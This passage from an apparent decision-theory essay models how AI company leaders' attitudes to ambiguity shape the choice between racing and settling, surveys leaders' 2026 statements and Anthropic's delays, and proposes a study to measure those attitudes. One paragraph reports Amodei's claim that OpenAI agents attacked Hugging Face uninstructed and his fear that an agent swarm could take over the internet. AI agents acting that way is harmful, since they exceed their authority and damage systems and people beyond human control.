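Her choice also depends on the straight line, which is unreliable for chances this small. On the curve that Li and colleagues fitted to their virus task, a chance judged to be 5% counts as about 16%, close to the 15% at which she is indifferent. If she judged the chance to be 2%, she would settle.

Racing could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose she puts the chance at 10% if she races and zero if she settles, and takes known odds at face value. If losses follow the same line as gains, the 10% counts as 22%. Racing is then worth 0.19 minus 22% of the harm, so she settles if the catastrophe is worse than about −0.18. If she is as pessimistic about losses as Anna, the 10% counts as 30%, and she settles if the catastrophe is worse than about −0.13. Few people would think that losing control of an AI system is less than a fifth as bad as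 dominance is good. A leader with an ambiguity attitude like Anna's would therefore race only if she thought catastrophe was very unlikely, mild, or no more likely when she races.

The last of these conditions matters most, because insensitivity exaggerates the step from impossible to possible and shrinks every other change. Suppose she thinks others will race anyway, so the chance of catastrophe is 8% if she settles and 10% if she joins in. She treats the 8% as 20.8% and the 10% as 22%, so joining in seems to add only 1.2 percentage points. If the share keeps its full value, she now settles only if the catastrophe is more than three times as bad as dominance is good. The neutral leader settles in all of these cases.

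A 5% chance of dominance tempts an AI leader because settling would leave her none. If settling gave her a 3% chance in addition to the share, racing would add only 1.2 points to her chance of dominance.

A settlement is also uncertain, because rivals may break it. If an ambiguity-averse leader thinks a rival is 80% likely to keep an agreement, she treats the 80% as 64%, so her share of the settlement is worth about 0.10 to her. A neutral leader would value it at 0.12. Monitoring that raised the estimate from 80% to near certainty would therefore add much more to the agreement's value for her than for a neutral leader.

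A leader who thinks she is likely to win does the opposite. If she believes her chance is 60%, she treats it as 52%. Offered a guaranteed share worth 0.55, she would settle, while a neutral leader would race. This attitude makes a company far behind more willing to gamble than a neutral one, and a company far ahead less willing.

A target can also change the choice, since missing it feels like a loss. Suppose that her investors expect an outcome worth 0.30. Settling now would leave her 0.15 short for certain. Racing offers a 5% chance of beating the target by 0.70 and a 95% chance of missing it by 0.30. If losses follow the same line as gains, she weights these chances as 19% and 73%. Racing is then worth about −0.09 and settling −0.15, so the target raises the advantage of racing from 0.04 to 0.06. This effect is small and depends on how she treats losses. It disappears with Anna's more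 pessimistic line for losses, and a leader who felt each shortfall twice as strongly as a gain would settle.

### What leaders said in 2026

Leaders' public arguments in 2026 were mostly about how large the chances are and whether anyone can change them. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to improve AI models more slowly. Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without any instruction to do so. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

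Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. This is an argument about the value of information, and a person who is neutral towards ambiguity could accept it, because they too prefer to learn more before an irreversible decision if the drawbacks of waiting are small enough.

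Amodei (2026) comes closer to the subject of ambiguity in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that careful developers and good laws can make the risks very small. He still opposes a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

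If Amodei is right, the 10% in the worked example depends partly on the leader's own choices, unlike the contents of an urn. People in the market-entry experiment of Gutierrez and colleagues preferred ambiguity when success depended on skill, so a leader who sees the risk as a matter of skill may tolerate unknown odds more easily. But Amodei's view could also be an accurate description of how AI accidents happen, and we can't tell from the essay whether a preference for skill-based bets influenced it.

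His critics disagree about the odds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. This is a version of the settlement in the example, but China might refuse it.

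Industry replies to the September essay were divided. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He added that companies don't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support.

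Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no need for a coordinated slowdown. He argued that customers will avoid models they can't trust and that companies face heavy liability for harm (The Standard, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model without asking anyone else to wait. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places him closer to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

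Two of these companies have also said that nobody should dominate. Zuckerberg wrote in an August essay that the power of advanced AI should be spread widely (reported in Mathur 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and they want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. If these leaders mean it, they value their own dominance less than in the worked example, and they may be racing mainly to stop somebody else from winning. But any company would have reason to say this, because openly seeking control would alarm customers and regulators.

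The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Donald Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins," called the safety warnings a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world. Someone who believes that winning is decisive and that AI will not cause a catastrophe will race, whatever their attitude to ambiguity.

Other officials sounded less certain, but none gave a probability. NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown* reports that China's foreign ministry criticised both fearmongering and "vicious competition", and that Vice President JD Vance acknowledged risks while telling Americans not to be afraid.

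### What Anthropic did

A company's actions could reveal more than its statements if slowing down requires a sacrifice, and Anthropic changed what it was willing to do during the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, Anthropic first pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. In November it acted without that condition, moving the start of training for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

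Amodei wants a law imposing a longer wait of 60 to 90 days on all frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that no incident prompted the delay.

A pledge that depends on every rival is like the settlement in the example because its value rests on the chance that the others keep to it. The new delay does not depend on anyone else, so it looks like a stronger signal. Yet the company may have given up little by delaying. Tech Trenches notes that only Anthropic knows the original schedule, that an October filing had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors, and that the company kept releasing products. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds were buying the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

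Amodei has pointed to a larger sacrifice, claiming in October that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead (quoted in Tech Trenches). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, nonetheless describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead on safety, which he thinks encourages others to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

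This mixture of short delays and refusals to stop fits insensitivity, but it also fits nearly every other attitude. Suppose a delay lowers a company's chance of leading from 20% to 18%. For a leader with Anna's attitude, the loss counts as only 1.2 points, whereas stopping altogether would give up a chance that counts as 28%. But a neutral leader would also mind losing two points much less than losing twenty.

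### Why conduct does not reveal the attitude

Four leaders with different reasons could all race in the worked example. The table leaves out catastrophe and shows what each believes.

| Why the leader races | Judged chance of dominance | What the chance counts as | What settling is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity attitude like Anna's | 5% | 19% | 0.15 |
| Optimism about winning | 20% | 20% | 0.15 |
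| Little interest in a share | 5% | 5% | 0.04 |
| Fear that the rival will break the agreement | 5% | 5% | 0.045, because the agreement has only a 30% chance of holding |

An observer sees the same decision each time, but the remedies would differ. A record of past forecasts might correct the optimist, and a way to verify the rival's conduct would reassure the fearful leader. Neither would have much effect on the leader who simply wants more than a share. A leader with Anna's attitude might change her mind if her advisers compared her chance directly with known odds of one in twenty.

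Beliefs about the rival are especially hard to pin down because experts disagree about what a slowdown would do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China is less likely to keep up its speed and overtake a slower United States than many people assume. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for something to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Even with the same attitude to ambiguity, a leader who accepts this estimate could slow down alone, while one who rejects it would keep racing.

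Risk attitude raises a similar difficulty. The share in the example is worth 0.15 because the leader would exchange it for a known 15% chance of dominance, so the figure already reflects her attitude to risk. A leader more willing to take risks would set it lower. An outsider who assumes 0.15 when a leader's true figure is 0.04 will mistake her willingness to gamble at known odds for a preference for unknown odds.

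Outsiders also cannot easily tell what a leader would lose by slowing down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued in September that companies have a selfish reason to slow down, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to huge liability claims. If so, a company may delay because it fears lawsuits. A leader may also race because investors would replace anyone who did not. Public statements are little help in identifying these motives, because leaders choose them for an audience.

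### A measurement that could separate the explanations

Baillon and colleagues' method, which uses six matching probabilities, could separate leaders' optimism from their attitude to ambiguity, because beliefs cancel out of its two indices. The events would have to come from the leaders' own field and resolve within months. For example, researchers could ask whether the participant's own company, its main rival or another company will top an independent ranking of AI models on a given date.

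The table shows the answers of two participants from companies that are currently behind. One has Anna's attitude, and the other is a neutral optimist. Both consider a bet on their own company as good as a bet with a known 19% chance of winning.

| Event | Insensitive participant's belief | Insensitive participant's matching probability | Neutral optimist's belief and matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
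| Own company leads | 5% | 19% | 19% |
| Main rival leads | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Another company leads | 80% | 64% | 61% |
| Own company or main rival | 20% | 28% | 39% |
| Own company or another | 85% | 67% | 80% |
| Main rival or another | 95% | 73% | 81% |

Their answers for pairs distinguish the two participants. The optimist gives 19% for her own company and 20% for the main rival, which add up to the 39% she gives for the pair. The insensitive participant gives 19% and 25% separately but only 28% for the two together. The insensitive participant's answers yield a = 0.4 and b = 0.08, while the optimist's yield zero for both.

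Bets on a participant's own company raise problems that bets on a share index do not. The participant could change the result by releasing a model early, or refuse out of loyalty to bet on a rival. Researchers could reduce the first problem by choosing a date only a few weeks away, and could repeat the task with rankings that exclude the participant's company. Inside information would not distort the measured attitudes, since it changes only beliefs. Researchers could also add a third set of bets, on a share index, to see how much participants' attitudes depend on feeling competent about AI.

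Four additions would cover the other explanations:

- To measure the value of a share, researchers could ask participants to choose between a guaranteed share and known chances of dominance, from 1% to 50%. This question would have to be hypothetical.
- To measure competitive pressure, they could ask about the same choice again, once with a rival certain to keep the agreement and once with a rival certain to break it.
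- To measure attitudes to unlikely losses, they could promise a donation and then offer bets that might reduce it.
- To measure optimism, they could ask for probabilities on many AI forecasts and compare them with what happens.

Researchers could then predict each participant's answer to a description of the AI race twice, once using their measured ambiguity attitude and once assuming they are neutral to ambiguity. If both sets of predictions were equally accurate, ambiguity attitude would explain nothing about the answers beyond what beliefs, values and competition already explain.

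A large donation to a charity of each participant's choice would suit wealthy people better than a small cash prize. Participants would have less reason to choose whatever looks responsible if they kept the charity private and the researchers published only group results. Some participants should make only one choice, which is certain to count, so that they can't hedge across several.

Because there are so few heads of frontier AI companies, a more realistic study would recruit perhaps 200 directors and senior managers of AI companies, together with officials who advise governments on AI. It would test each person twice, about six months apart. Executives of similar age and income in other industries would make a better comparison group than students.

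Unlikely events would remain the hardest to study. A judged probability of 5% is at the edge of the reliable range, so the researchers would need several events with chances between 5% and 20% to see whether a straight line still fits there. They could not offer bets on dominance itself. Even if a court or panel could decide who had achieved it, the payment would come years later, and a donation would mean little to someone who had just gained control of the world economy.
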